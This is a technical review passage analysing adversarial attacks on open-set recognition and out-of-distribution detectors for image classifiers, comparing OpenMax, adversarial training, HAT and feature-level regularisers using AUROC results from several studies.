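In a linear model, raising the maximum logit is never harder than lowering it. Let $w_1$ be the weights of the class with the largest logit. A perturbation that changes each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise or lower this logit by up to $\varepsilon \lVert w_1 \rVert_1$. The maximum can therefore rise by at least that much, but it can fall by at most that much, and by less if another class takes over. A deep network is only roughly linear near an image, so this is a reason to expect the same asymmetry there, not a proof. Dietterich and Guyer had similarly predicted that it would be very easy to raise at least one logit, and that it might also be possible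 to lower enough of them to cause false alarms. The experiments were designed to test this prediction.

### The TinyImageNet experiment

Enevoldsen and colleagues attacked a network that Vaze and colleagues had trained on 20 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs from ImageNet. The other 180 classes served as unseen classes. The network, a light version of the VGG design, had no adversarial defence. Its closed-set accuracy averaged 84.2% over five ways of splitting the classes. On the split used for the attacks, the maximum logit gave an AUROC of 0.83 on unaltered images.

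The table gives the AUROC under informed attacks.

| Attack | Images altered | One step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| False novelty | known classes only | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| False familiarity | unseen classes only | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The iterative attack works like PGD but adapts the step size for each pixel. In the bottom right entry, an altered unseen image outscored an unaltered known image in about 99% of pairs. When the attacker used both attacks together, the ranking was almost completely reversed.

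Perturbation size may explain some of the difference between the one-step and iterative attacks. According to the text, the iterative attacks used the same $\varepsilon$ or a smaller one, but the figure caption lists 0.04 for the one-step false novelty attack and 0.07 for the iterative one. Both false familiarity attacks used 0.07, so their comparison is fair. These perturbations are also fairly large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.07 is about 18 of the 255 brightness levels, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues allow 8 on CIFAR-10.

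With uninformed attacks, the ranking changes, and false novelty attacks reduced AUROC more than false familiarity attacks at the same $\varepsilon$. A false familiarity attack can raise the median score of all test images above the 99th percentile of the original scores. But it raises the scores of known and unseen images together, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it changes little.

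Uninformed false novelty attacks couldn't push the median score below the 1st percentile of the original scores, but after the attacks the scores no longer reliably ranked known images above unseen ones. The attacks appear to lower the scores of known images more than those of unseen ones, so the two groups overlap. Suppose three known images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three unseen images score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. If an attack lowers each known score by 0.4 and each unseen score by 0.1, AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.61.

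Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried to turn this difference into a defence. They attacked each image themselves, measured how much its maximum logit changed, and used the change as a familiarity score. The best version had an AUROC of 0.81 on otherwise unaltered images, slightly below the 0.83 of the plain maximum logit. The change correlated strongly with the original maximum logit, and was about the same for known and unseen images that started with the same maximum logit. It therefore seems to add little information beyond the maximum logit itself.

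One dataset, one small network and one familiarity score are a narrow basis for general conclusions, but there is evidence of the same weakness elsewhere. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) attacked detectors that separate CIFAR-10 from other datasets, changing pixels by at most 1/255. At the threshold that keeps 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector that did best on unaltered images accepted 4.17% of outside images without the attack and 99.02% under it. The attack raised the scores of outside images and lowered those of CIFAR-10 images, which makes it harsher than an attack on only one group.

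### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

For the six scores above, the attack's effect depends heavily on which images the attacker alters. Suppose each attack can move a score by 0.2, and the system accepts images that score at least 0.55.

| Images altered | Known scores | Unseen scores | AUROC | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| Unseen only | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.78 | 2 of 6 |
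| Known only | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.78 | 2 of 6 |
| Both | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.44 | 4 of 6 |

When the attacker alters both groups, each known image's score falls by 0.2 and each unseen image's score rises by 0.2, so the difference between them falls by 0.4 for every pair. This has the same effect on AUROC as moving one group's scores by 0.4. Results from attacks on one group are therefore hard to compare with results from attacks on both, even at the same $\varepsilon$.

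The attacker gets two of the three unseen images accepted whether or not somebody also alters the known ones, so the harsher figure doesn't mean that any individual image is easier to attack. For an operator who is worried about a single intruder, the share of altered unseen images that pass the threshold is more informative than an AUROC that assumes an attack on every image.

AUROC can also stay high when an attack succeeds. If an uninformed attacker adds 0.4 to all six scores, AUROC stays at 1.00, but the system accepts all three unseen images. Enevoldsen and colleagues' conclusion that false familiarity attacks are effective only when the attacker is informed holds for the ranking, but not for a system whose operator set the threshold in advance on unaltered images. For a given objective and $\varepsilon$, an unseen image receives the same perturbation from an informed attacker as from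 an uninformed one. In the informed experiment, that perturbation could raise the median score of unseen images above the 99th percentile of the original test scores. At least half of them would then pass almost any usable threshold. The uninformed attack leaves AUROC high only because it also raises the scores of known images.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the unseen image has the higher score in most pairs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues call this performing worse than random detection, which is correct but easy to misread because it applies only under attack. A coin toss would have an AUROC of 0.5 with or without an attack, since changing the image doesn't affect the coin, whereas the TinyImageNet network has an AUROC of 0.83 on unaltered images.

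Reversing the rule to reject images with high scores wouldn't help either. If the attacker didn't react, the AUROC on altered images in the TinyImageNet table would rise from 0.01 to 0.99. But the AUROC on unaltered images would fall to 0.17, so the attacker could do plenty of damage without altering any images.

An AUROC near 0.5 is also ambiguous. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.3, where the noise in the images is plainly visible, every objective for the uninformed false novelty attack gave roughly this value. Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute the result to scores that have become random. Random scores can't produce an AUROC of 0.01, which requires the scores to move consistently in the direction the attacker chose.

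### Does OpenMax reject adversarial images?

OpenMax seems well suited to stopping attacks because it checks whether an image's activation vector is close to the mean of the predicted class. An attack that only makes one logit large may leave the vector far from that mean. Bendale and Boult wrote that OpenMax gives a rejection probability for unknown images, for fooling images "and even for many adversarial images". The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) repeats this claim without a new test.

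Bendale and Boult didn't test the claim in their experiments, which used 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unseen classes and 15,000 fooling images. A network labels fooling images confidently although people can't recognise anything in them. Bendale and Boult left out adversarial images because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose. Their 2015 text gives only one worked example, in which tiny changes make a network label a hammerhead shark as a scuba diver. OpenMax rejects the altered image but, after a slight blur, accepts it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79.

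They argue that, for other adversarial images, an attacker can only get past OpenMax by raising the target class's score while keeping the scores of the other 999 classes in a plausible pattern, which leaves far fewer images to choose from. They expected OpenMax to reject most attacks between distant classes but miss attacks between similar ones, such as a hammerhead altered so that it is classified as a great white shark.

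OpenMax can fail even when it rejects an attacked image. Rejecting the altered hammerhead prevents a wrong label, but the image still shows a known class, so OpenMax has wrongly treated it as novel. An attacker who wanted the shark to go unrecognised would have succeeded.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested the argument directly. (They say that the original OpenMax paper reported results on adversarial images, which its 2015 text contradicts.) Their attack, called LOTS, chooses a target activation vector $t$ and repeatedly changes the image to reduce

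$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert t - v(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $v(x)$ is the image's activation vector. It stops when the system gives the target label, or fails after 500 steps.

The experiment compared two targets for each class. One, the aiming vector, has 100 for the chosen class and −100 for every other, and an attacker who ignored OpenMax might use it. The other is the class mean that OpenMax uses. The attacks were meant to make a GoogLeNet network classify each of twelve images as every possible class in turn. Eight images showed known classes, and four were unrecognisable patterns or noise. The table gives success rates averaged over the images in each group.

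| Final layer | Target | Known-class images | Unrecognisable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | aiming vector | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Softmax | class mean | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| OpenMax | aiming vector | 81.2% | 77.3% |
| OpenMax | class mean | 99.5% | 95.9% |

OpenMax stopped about a fifth of the attacks that used the aiming vector. A real image doesn't produce that vector's activations of 100 and −100, so moving towards it can take the image away from the class mean, and OpenMax then transfers more of the logit to "unknown". This protection disappeared when the attacker aimed at the mean instead, because the Weibull probability $F_k$ shrinks with the distance to the mean and the target class keeps nearly all of its logit. The attacker could easily keep the other 999 scores plausible, because the mean already contains a plausible value for each.

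The attacks on unrecognisable images are false familiarity attacks. OpenMax had labelled all four images as unknown, but the attacker got it to accept altered versions as a chosen class about 96% of the time. Rozsa and colleagues also compared the altered images with the originals on a measure of perceived similarity. When the attacker aimed at class means, the changes needed to fool OpenMax were not significantly more or less visible than those needed to fool softmax.

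The test may overstate the weakness, because Rozsa and colleagues accepted whichever class had the highest probability, whereas the full OpenMax rule also rejects an image when that probability is too low. In one example, their attack changed the label of a stingray image to "goldfish" with a probability of only 28.9%, which a strict threshold might have rejected. But the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. More steps would have brought the image closer to the goldfish mean, where OpenMax has no basis for distinguishing it from an average goldfish.

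OpenMax may still catch attackers who don't know it is there, since they have no reason to target its class means. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) similarly concludes that OpenMax is more robust than softmax, but not against sophisticated attacks.

No one seems to have retested OpenMax under attack in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), which examined 16 other methods that add a score to a trained network. It tested whether these methods detect images made to fool the classifier, but didn't attack the scores themselves. Even so, it rates only two of the methods as partly robust and none as fully robust.

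## How much protection do standard defences keep when unseen classes appear?

Standard defences keep some of their protection when unseen classes appear, and how much depends mainly on what the attacker targets. Adversarial training restores 23% to 73% of the AUROC that an undefended network loses to attacks on the predicted label. Against attacks on the familiarity score, it prevents a complete reversal of the ranking but often leaves AUROC well below 50%.

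Most of the evidence comes from two tests. Shao and colleagues held out classes from the same dataset but used only label attacks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used rejection attacks but took their unseen images from other datasets. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) later combined held-out classes with rejection attacks.

### Held-out classes and label attacks

Shao and colleagues split each dataset at random into known and unseen classes. CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house-number digits) each have six known and four unseen classes, and TinyImageNet has 20 known and 180 unseen. Results for these three datasets are averaged over three splits. Their follow-up, *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, adds ImageNet with 100 known and 900 unseen classes.

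The test compares three versions of ResNet-18, a standard network design. The first has no defence and learned from clean images. The second used adversarial training. The third, feature denoising, adds layers to an adversarially trained network that filter its internal feature maps, where perturbations show up as activity in parts of the image that are irrelevant to its class. All three use OpenMax at test time. (Shao and colleagues also proposed their own Open-Set Defense Network, which did better than these three under attack.)

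The table gives results under PGD, in per cent. The attack altered both known and unseen images.

| Dataset | Measure | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | Feature denoising, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | accuracy | 96.0 | 39.3 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | AUROC | 91.3 | 54.1 | 65.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 93.1 | 13.0 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 81.2 | 45.6 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
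| TinyImageNet | accuracy | 56.8 | 4.4 | 40.4 | 39.4 |
| TinyImageNet | AUROC | 59.5 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet | accuracy | 64.8 | 0.4 | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet | AUROC | 68.5 | 49.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 |

(The introduction to the 2020 paper gives a clean accuracy of 96.0% for CIFAR-10. In the full tables that is the SVHN figure, and CIFAR-10 has 93.1%.)

Accuracy and AUROC start from different levels and fall by different amounts, so the raw gains are hard to compare. A simple remedy is to calculate what share of the loss the defence recovers:

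$$r = \frac{\text{defended under attack} - \text{undefended under attack}}{\text{undefended on clean images} - \text{undefended under attack}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, for example, the attack costs the undefended network 80.1 points of accuracy. Adversarial training gets back 59.5 of them, or 74%.

| Dataset | Adversarial training, accuracy | Adversarial training, AUROC | Feature denoising, accuracy | Feature denoising, AUROC |
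|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 64% | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74% | 65% | 74% | 68% |
| TinyImageNet | 69% | 73% | 67% | 69% |
| ImageNet | 51% | 23% | 50% | 15% |

Shao and colleagues concluded that defences trained on known classes "do not generalize well to open-set samples". This reasonably describes the results on SVHN and ImageNet, where the recovered share of AUROC is less than half the recovered share of accuracy. It describes the CIFAR-10 results poorly, because the two shares are close.

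On TinyImageNet the defence recovers a slightly higher share of the lost AUROC, but this result deserves less weight because the undefended network had a clean AUROC of only 59.5% and lost only 10.9 points under attack. *TriScore* (2026) reports 71.7% for the plain maximum softmax probability with 20 known TinyImageNet classes, and the network that Enevoldsen and colleagues attacked started at 83%. If Shao and colleagues' undefended network had fallen from 71.7% to the same 48.6%, the defended network's 56.6% would be a recovery of about 35%. Their CIFAR-10 baseline of 81.2% is more typical, as *TriScore* reports 85.5% for six known classes.

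The recovery also looks smaller when the system has to use a fixed threshold. In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues treated all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and used ImageNet photographs and LSUN scenes as unseen images. They set the OpenMax threshold at 0.95 and measured the macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class, including "unknown", and averages over the classes. PGD cut the undefended network's score from between 76 and 82 to between 4 and 7. Adversarial training raised it to about 35, recovering 37% to 42% of the loss, and feature denoising raised it to between 41 and 44, recovering about half. This is the only one of these PGD tests in which the denoising layers clearly improve the result. In the AUROC results for the three smaller datasets, the difference between the two defences is smaller than the variation between splits.

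These figures have a more basic limitation as evidence about unseen classes. The attack altered both groups of images, so AUROC may have fallen because known images came to look unfamiliar, which would be a failure on known classes. Shao and colleagues also report results on unaltered images only for the undefended network. If the adversarially trained SVHN network already had an AUROC of, say, 70% on those images, the attack would have lowered it by only five points, and most of the shortfall would come from the training itself.

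### How demanding were the attacks?

The PGD attack took five steps of 0.01, so it could move each pixel by up to 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 of the 255 brightness levels, more than the 8 that Azizmalayeri and colleagues allow. Five steps is rather few, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that ten were enough to evaluate comparable defences, so the number of steps is probably not the main weakness of the evaluation. Another weakness is that the defences trained on the same attack settings that they later faced.

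The choice of labels matters more. For images from unseen classes, the attack uses the network's prediction as a substitute label, which can make these images easier to reject.

The attack pushes known images away from their true labels, but this can also make them look more familiar. If the network has already mistaken a cat for a dog, pushing the image away from "cat" can raise the dog logit further, which makes the cat look more familiar and raises AUROC. This could affect many images on TinyImageNet, where the undefended network misclassifies 43% of clean known-class images. The undefended network's AUROC never falls much below 50%, which shows that the attack is mild. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' experiment, attacks aimed at the familiarity score reduced AUROC to 1%.

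The one-step FGSM results raise a different doubt, because the adversarially trained network is more accurate under attack than the undefended network is on unaltered images. The accuracies are 66.6% and 56.8% on TinyImageNet, and 70.2% and 64.8% on ImageNet.

Shao and colleagues attribute the TinyImageNet result to overfitting. With 20 classes and 500 images per class, a large network can memorise the training set, and adversarial training gives it more varied images to learn from. This could well explain why the defended network beats the undefended one. But a working attack should still lower the defended network's accuracy, so if overfitting is the whole explanation, that network must score above 66.6% on clean images. Shao and colleagues don't report that figure.

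Another possibility is label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation in a single predictable step. A network trained on such images can learn to recognise the pattern that FGSM adds to pictures of horses and use it as a clue that the label is "horse", so the perturbation helps it classify the image.

Two comparisons suggest that this happened to some degree. First, the FGSM attack had a limit of 0.3, six times the distance that PGD could cover, yet it did much less damage to the defended networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has an accuracy of 87.4% under FGSM and 72.5% under PGD. Secondly, Shao and colleagues also generated attacks on a different network and applied the resulting images to the defended ones. An attacker who can see the defended network's own weights should do at least as much damage as one who can't. With PGD that is what happened, since accuracy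 on CIFAR-10 was 72.5% under the direct attack and 82.0% under the transferred one. With FGSM the order reversed:

| Accuracy of adversarial training under FGSM | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 88.6% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 79.7% |

The CIFAR-10 figure for the transferred attack varies by 11 points between splits, so the SVHN comparison is the firmer of the two.

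Label leaking could also explain why, on SVHN under direct FGSM, adversarial training recovers 86% of the lost accuracy but only 14% of the lost AUROC. For unseen digits, the attack uses the network's predicted label. A network that has learned to infer labels from perturbations would therefore become more confident in that prediction, making the digits harder to recognise as unseen. Under transferred FGSM, where the perturbation should be a weaker clue to the label, AUROC is higher (76.7% compared with 61.4%) although accuracy is lower.

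Overfitting probably plays a part too. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training also beats the clean baseline, by 60.3% to 56.8%, when the attacker covers part of each image with a small crafted rectangle. FGSM's characteristic pattern can't explain that result. Either way, the FGSM accuracies are a poor measure of protection, and the PGD results are the ones to rely on.

### Attacks on the familiarity score

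Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector directly. The known classes were all those of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the unseen images came from eight other datasets, including handwritten digits, indoor and outdoor scenes, flowers and household objects. They used PGD, with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, to lower the familiarity scores of known images, raise those of unseen ones, or both.

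Besides ordinary adversarial training, they tested helper-based adversarial training, or HAT, which tries to give up less clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, set out its loss for an image $x$ with label $y$:

$$\text{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \text{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\, \text{CE}\big(f(x + 2\delta), \tilde{y}\big).$$

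Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy loss, KL measures how much two lists of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any change that a perturbation makes to the probabilities. An earlier defence called TRADES uses only these two terms. The third term takes an image perturbed twice as far and trains the network to give it the label $\tilde{y}$ that an undefended network gives to $x + \delta$. This discourages the network from keeping its prediction constant over a wider region than the attack can reach.

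The second term doesn't use a label, so a developer could compute it for a truck as easily as for a horse. It also keeps all the probabilities steady, including the maximum softmax probability, whereas ordinary adversarial training rewards only the probability of the correct class. But HAT trains only on images of known classes.

The table gives AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10, averaged over the eight other datasets. The undefended network is a vision transformer, a stronger design, so its row is only a rough reference point.

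| Defence and score | No attack | Known images attacked | Unseen images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, softmax | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training, softmax | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial training, OpenMax | 80.5 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 20.8 |
| HAT, softmax | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training with OpenMax had an AUROC of 68.8% in Shao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, but here it has 20.8% when the attack covers both groups. HAT's AUROC under that attack is about twice as high. HAT outperforms ordinary adversarial training in every comparison in the table, and its advantage is larger under attack than on clean images.

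All results are lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Adversarial training with softmax falls from 60.3% to 32.4% when the attacker alters images from known classes, to 25.0% when the attacker alters images from unseen classes, and to 8.5% when the attacker alters both. HAT does best with a score based on distance to the class means, adjusted for how the features spread. Its result falls from 81.0% to 36.3% when the attacker alters both.

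Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that attacking both groups effectively doubles the perturbation, and they consider attacks on one group more realistic. They repeated the experiment with the perturbation halved from 8/255 to 4/255, so their results can be used to check the doubling. If it were exact, attacking both groups at 4/255 would give the same AUROC as attacking one group at 8/255.

| Defence and score | Both groups, 4/255 | Known only, 8/255 | Unseen only, 8/255 |
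|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, softmax | 39.4 | 46.2 | 44.2 |
| Adversarial training, OpenMax | 48.9 | 46.8 | 50.8 |
| HAT, softmax | 54.1 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 63.3 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

The match is close except in the first row, so the very poor results for attacks on both groups mostly reflect a larger total shift. Attacking only one group still does a lot of damage. Even HAT with OpenMax loses 17 points of AUROC when the attacker alters only unseen images.

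The defences keep much more of their protection against smaller perturbations. With perturbations limited to 4/255 on one group of images, HAT with OpenMax keeps an AUROC of about 73% or 74%, and adversarial training with OpenMax keeps about 65% or 67%. Both networks were trained against perturbations twice that size.

Two of the eight datasets make the averages harder to interpret. One contains handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs and are unusually hard to disguise as a known class. When the attacker alters only unseen images, adversarial training with OpenMax has an AUROC of 72.9% on digits. Excluding digits lowers its average from 50.8% over all eight datasets to 47.7% over the remaining seven. The other dataset contains bird photographs, although "bird" is a CIFAR-10 class. Azizmalayeri and colleagues count these as images that the detector should reject, but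 under the definition of open-set recognition, a system is right to accept a bird as a known class.

### Are unseen classes really less protected?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues write that adversarial training is weak because it has no information about outliers and so is robust only on the known classes, which fits the missing-label argument. If that were right, attacks on unseen images should do clearly more damage than attacks on known images.

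Attacks on images from unseen classes were not consistently more or less harmful than attacks on images from known classes. The 16 comparisons cover two defences, adversarial training and HAT, each with four familiarity scores on two datasets. The attack on known classes did more damage in nine comparisons, the attack on unseen classes did more in six, and one was a tie. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with softmax had an AUROC of 46.2% when the attacker altered images from known classes and 44.2% when the attacker altered images from unseen ones. With OpenMax, the attack on known classes did more damage.

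AUROC is also nearly the same whether the known or the unseen images are attacked when all the unseen images come from CIFAR-100. This comparison is useful because CIFAR-100 consists of the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, while averaging over eight very different datasets could hide a real difference. For a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training and OpenMax, AUROC is 44.4% with the known images under attack and 43.9% with the unseen ones under attack.

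These comparisons could make unseen images look worse protected than they are if the same perturbation raises scores more easily than it lowers them, as Enevoldsen and colleagues found on an undefended network. The results show no sign of the opposite bias, which could hide a weakness on unseen images, but the experiment wasn't designed to rule it out.

The poor results more likely occur because adversarial training doesn't protect the decision to reject an input very well for any class. An attack can change that decision without changing the label, and on CIFAR-10 attacks often change even the label.

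Some of the protection that a closed-set defence gives to familiarity scores does seem to extend to unseen classes. The defence "fails to generalise" partly because it gave those scores little protection to begin with.

### Held-out classes and rejection attacks together

The two main tests differ in both the attack and the source of the unseen images, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Mirzaei and colleagues tested the missing combination. They randomly split each dataset into 60% known and 40% unseen classes, repeated this five times, and attacked the familiarity scores of both groups with 1,000 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also ran a version that took the unseen images from whole other datasets.

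The table gives AUROC in per cent for adversarial training without any examples of outside classes.

| Known classes from | Unseen images from | No attack | Both groups attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | held-out classes | 65.2 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | other datasets | 80.5 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | held-out classes | 61.7 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | other datasets | 70.0 | 12.7 |

Without an attack, held-out classes are harder to recognise as new than unseen images from other sources, by about 15 points on CIFAR-10. Under attack, they are slightly easier to recognise as new. The source of the unseen images therefore has little to do with the low figures under attack.

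That leaves the difference between the attacks. On similar six-and-four splits of CIFAR-10, Shao and colleagues found an AUROC of 68.8% for adversarial training under label attacks, while Mirzaei and colleagues found 20.6% under rejection attacks, even though their attacks could change each pixel less. Mirzaei and colleagues used 1,000 steps and ten random starts, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues got similarly low figures with ten steps and one start, so the extra computation can't explain much of the gap. The comparison is approximate because the networks also differ in their training and in how they score familiarity. Even so, a gap of nearly 50 points is hard to explain without the difference in what the attacks target.

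Adversarial training works slightly better on simpler images. Under attack, the AUROC of adversarially trained models falls from 80.2% to 36.1% with held-out classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 72.5% to 29.8% with those of Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). An undefended vision transformer falls to 2.9% and 2.0% on the same tests, so adversarial training does provide some protection.

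This isn't an independent replication, because Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and Rohban co-wrote both papers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, at a different university, reach a compatible conclusion from a worked example. They argue that robustness to both kinds of rejection attack requires training on attacked images from both inside and outside the known classes.

### The cost on clean images

Adversarial training lowers performance even without an attack. On six known CIFAR-10 classes, *TriScore* reports a clean AUROC of 85.5% for an undefended network, and Mirzaei and colleagues report 65.2% for an adversarially trained one. The networks aren't matched, so the 20-point difference is only a rough estimate of the loss.

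Standard defences probably weaken the detection of unseen classes somewhat, because this ability tends to go together with accuracy on known classes. Vaze and colleagues trained three open-set methods on the standard small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and AUROC. Across different network designs on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes that resemble the known ones and 0.63 for easier ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was almost perfect. Lyons Keenan and colleagues state that every method that effectively raises accuracy under attack also lowers it considerably on clean images. If both findings hold, a defence that lowers clean accuracy will usually also lower clean AUROC.

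Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the correlation. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Minimising the cross-entropy loss with unlimited data would produce a perfectly calibrated classifier. They suggest that a network with a lower test error is probably closer to that ideal, so its low confidence is a better sign that something is wrong, such as the image belonging to a new class. Extending this to new classes is an assumption, since calibration concerns only images of known classes.

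Adversarial training weakens this argument because it minimises the loss on perturbed images, so even with unlimited data the network need not be calibrated on clean ones. It might therefore detect unseen classes worse than its clean accuracy would suggest. Vaze and colleagues measured the correlation on networks trained to perform well on clean images, so it can't settle whether this happens.

The comparison between adversarial training and HAT gives the link some support. HAT is designed to lose less clean accuracy, and in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' experiments it has the higher clean AUROC with all four familiarity scores on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by margins of about one to 16 points. But HAT changes more than accuracy, so this doesn't prove that accuracy is the cause.

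Under attack, higher accuracy on known classes does not reliably come with better rejection of unseen ones, however closely the two are linked on clean images. In Shao and colleagues' PGD results, adversarial training has higher accuracy on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 (75.8% and 72.5%) but lower AUROC (65.3% and 68.8%), although the undefended network's clean AUROC is ten points higher on SVHN. On ImageNet, the defended network under FGSM is 5 points more accurate than the undefended network on clean images, but its AUROC is 8 points lower. Someone who chose between defences by their accuracy under attack could therefore pick one that is worse at rejecting unseen classes.

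## What can a feature-level regulariser protect without using labels?

A feature-level regulariser doesn't need a correct label to limit how far a perturbation moves an image's familiarity score. The limit can therefore apply to an image from an unknown class, such as a truck, as well as one from a known class, such as a horse. But the regulariser keeps the decision stable only if the feature moves very little compared with the image's distance from the threshold, and it can't correct the score of a truck that the system already accepts. In the largest tests of the idea, which use CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, fine-tuning without labels preserves accuracy on new datasets better than fine-tuning with labels, but it isn't consistently more robust to attack.

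### Regularisers with and without labels

A feature-level regulariser constrains the feature $\phi(x)$ itself, either through an extra term in the training loss or through the design of the network's layers.

Some regularisers use labels to arrange the known classes in feature space. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presents one of these, the prototype conformity loss. According to *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019), the reasoning behind it is that attacks succeed because the features of different classes lie close together. The loss therefore forces each class into a region of its own, as far as possible from the others. With a centre $c_k$ for each of $K$ classes, a simplified loss of this kind is

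$$\lVert \phi(x) - c_y \rVert - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \ne y} \lVert \phi(x) - c_k \rVert .$$

Minimising this loss pulls an image towards the centre of its own class $y$ and pushes it away from the other centres. The metric-learning losses common in face matching work similarly.

A developer can't compute this loss for a truck, because the truck has no centre $c_y$. Training might still help indirectly if it confines the animals to small regions with wide gaps between them, which leaves more room for a truck's features to fall outside those regions. But the loss doesn't keep trucks out of the animal regions, and a network that has learned to map very varied photographs into six small regions may map a truck into one of them too.

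Other regularisers limit movement, so they don't need to know where a feature belongs. One option is to penalise the distance between the features of a clean image and its perturbed version. Another is to build the network from layers that can't amplify small changes. (Feature denoising with a reconstruction loss also shapes features without labels, but by way of a rebuilt image.)

| Regulariser | Needs labels | What it constrains | Where the constraint applies |
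|---|---|---|---|
| Pull features to class centres and separate the centres | yes | position | training images |
| Keep clean and perturbed features close | no | movement | training images |
| Keep features close to those of an earlier model | no | position and movement | training images |
| Limit the network's Lipschitz constant | no | movement | every image |

A penalty can still depend on the class list when the loss uses no labels, because the training images usually show known classes. A developer could, however, add any unlabelled photographs.

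### From a stable feature to a stable rejection

Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ moves an image's feature by a distance $d = \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x) \rVert$. Each logit is $z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$. The bias $b_k$ cancels when we subtract, so the logit changes by

$$|z_k(x+\delta) - z_k(x)| = |w_k \cdot (\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x))| \le \lVert w_k \rVert\, d .$$

Let $W$ be the largest of the weight norms $\lVert w_k \rVert$, and let the familiarity score $S(x)$ be the maximum logit. Whichever class has the highest logit after the attack, that logit has risen by at most $Wd$, and before the attack it was no higher than $S(x)$. The new maximum is therefore at most $S(x) + Wd$. Swapping the two images gives the same limit on a fall, so

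$$|S(x+\delta) - S(x)| \le W d .$$

This derivation doesn't use a correct label or assume that the image belongs to a known class. If the largest weight norm is 2 and the perturbation can move a truck's feature by at most 0.1, the truck's score can rise by at most 0.2, so a truck that scores 0.3 below the threshold stays rejected. If the feature can move by 0.2, the score might rise by 0.4, and the bound no longer guarantees rejection. The truck may still be rejected, because the score rises by the full 0.4 only if the class with the highest logit also has the longest weight vector and the feature moves exactly along it.

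Other familiarity scores have similar bounds. The distance to the nearest class mean changes by at most $d$, and the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability by at most $2Wd$. For cosine similarity, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, prove a bound that covers any comparison vector $v$. For two image features $a$ and $b$,

$$|\cos(a, v) - \cos(b, v)| \le \frac{2\,\lVert a - b \rVert}{\max(\lVert a \rVert, \lVert b \rVert)} .$$

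The guarantee is stated for the features that two versions of a network give to one image, but the proof works for any two vectors, so it also covers an image before and after an attack. If a feature has length 10 and moves by 1, its cosine similarity to any fixed vector can change by at most 0.2. The limit depends on the movement divided by the feature's length, so the guarantee is weaker for short features. If unseen classes do have shorter features, as Vaze and colleagues observed, the guarantee is weakest for the images that open-set recognition adds.

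The same $d$ also limits label changes, because the lead of class $a$ over class $b$ can shrink by at most $\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert\, d$. A stable feature can therefore keep both the label and the rejection decision stable, as long as the image starts far enough from both boundaries.

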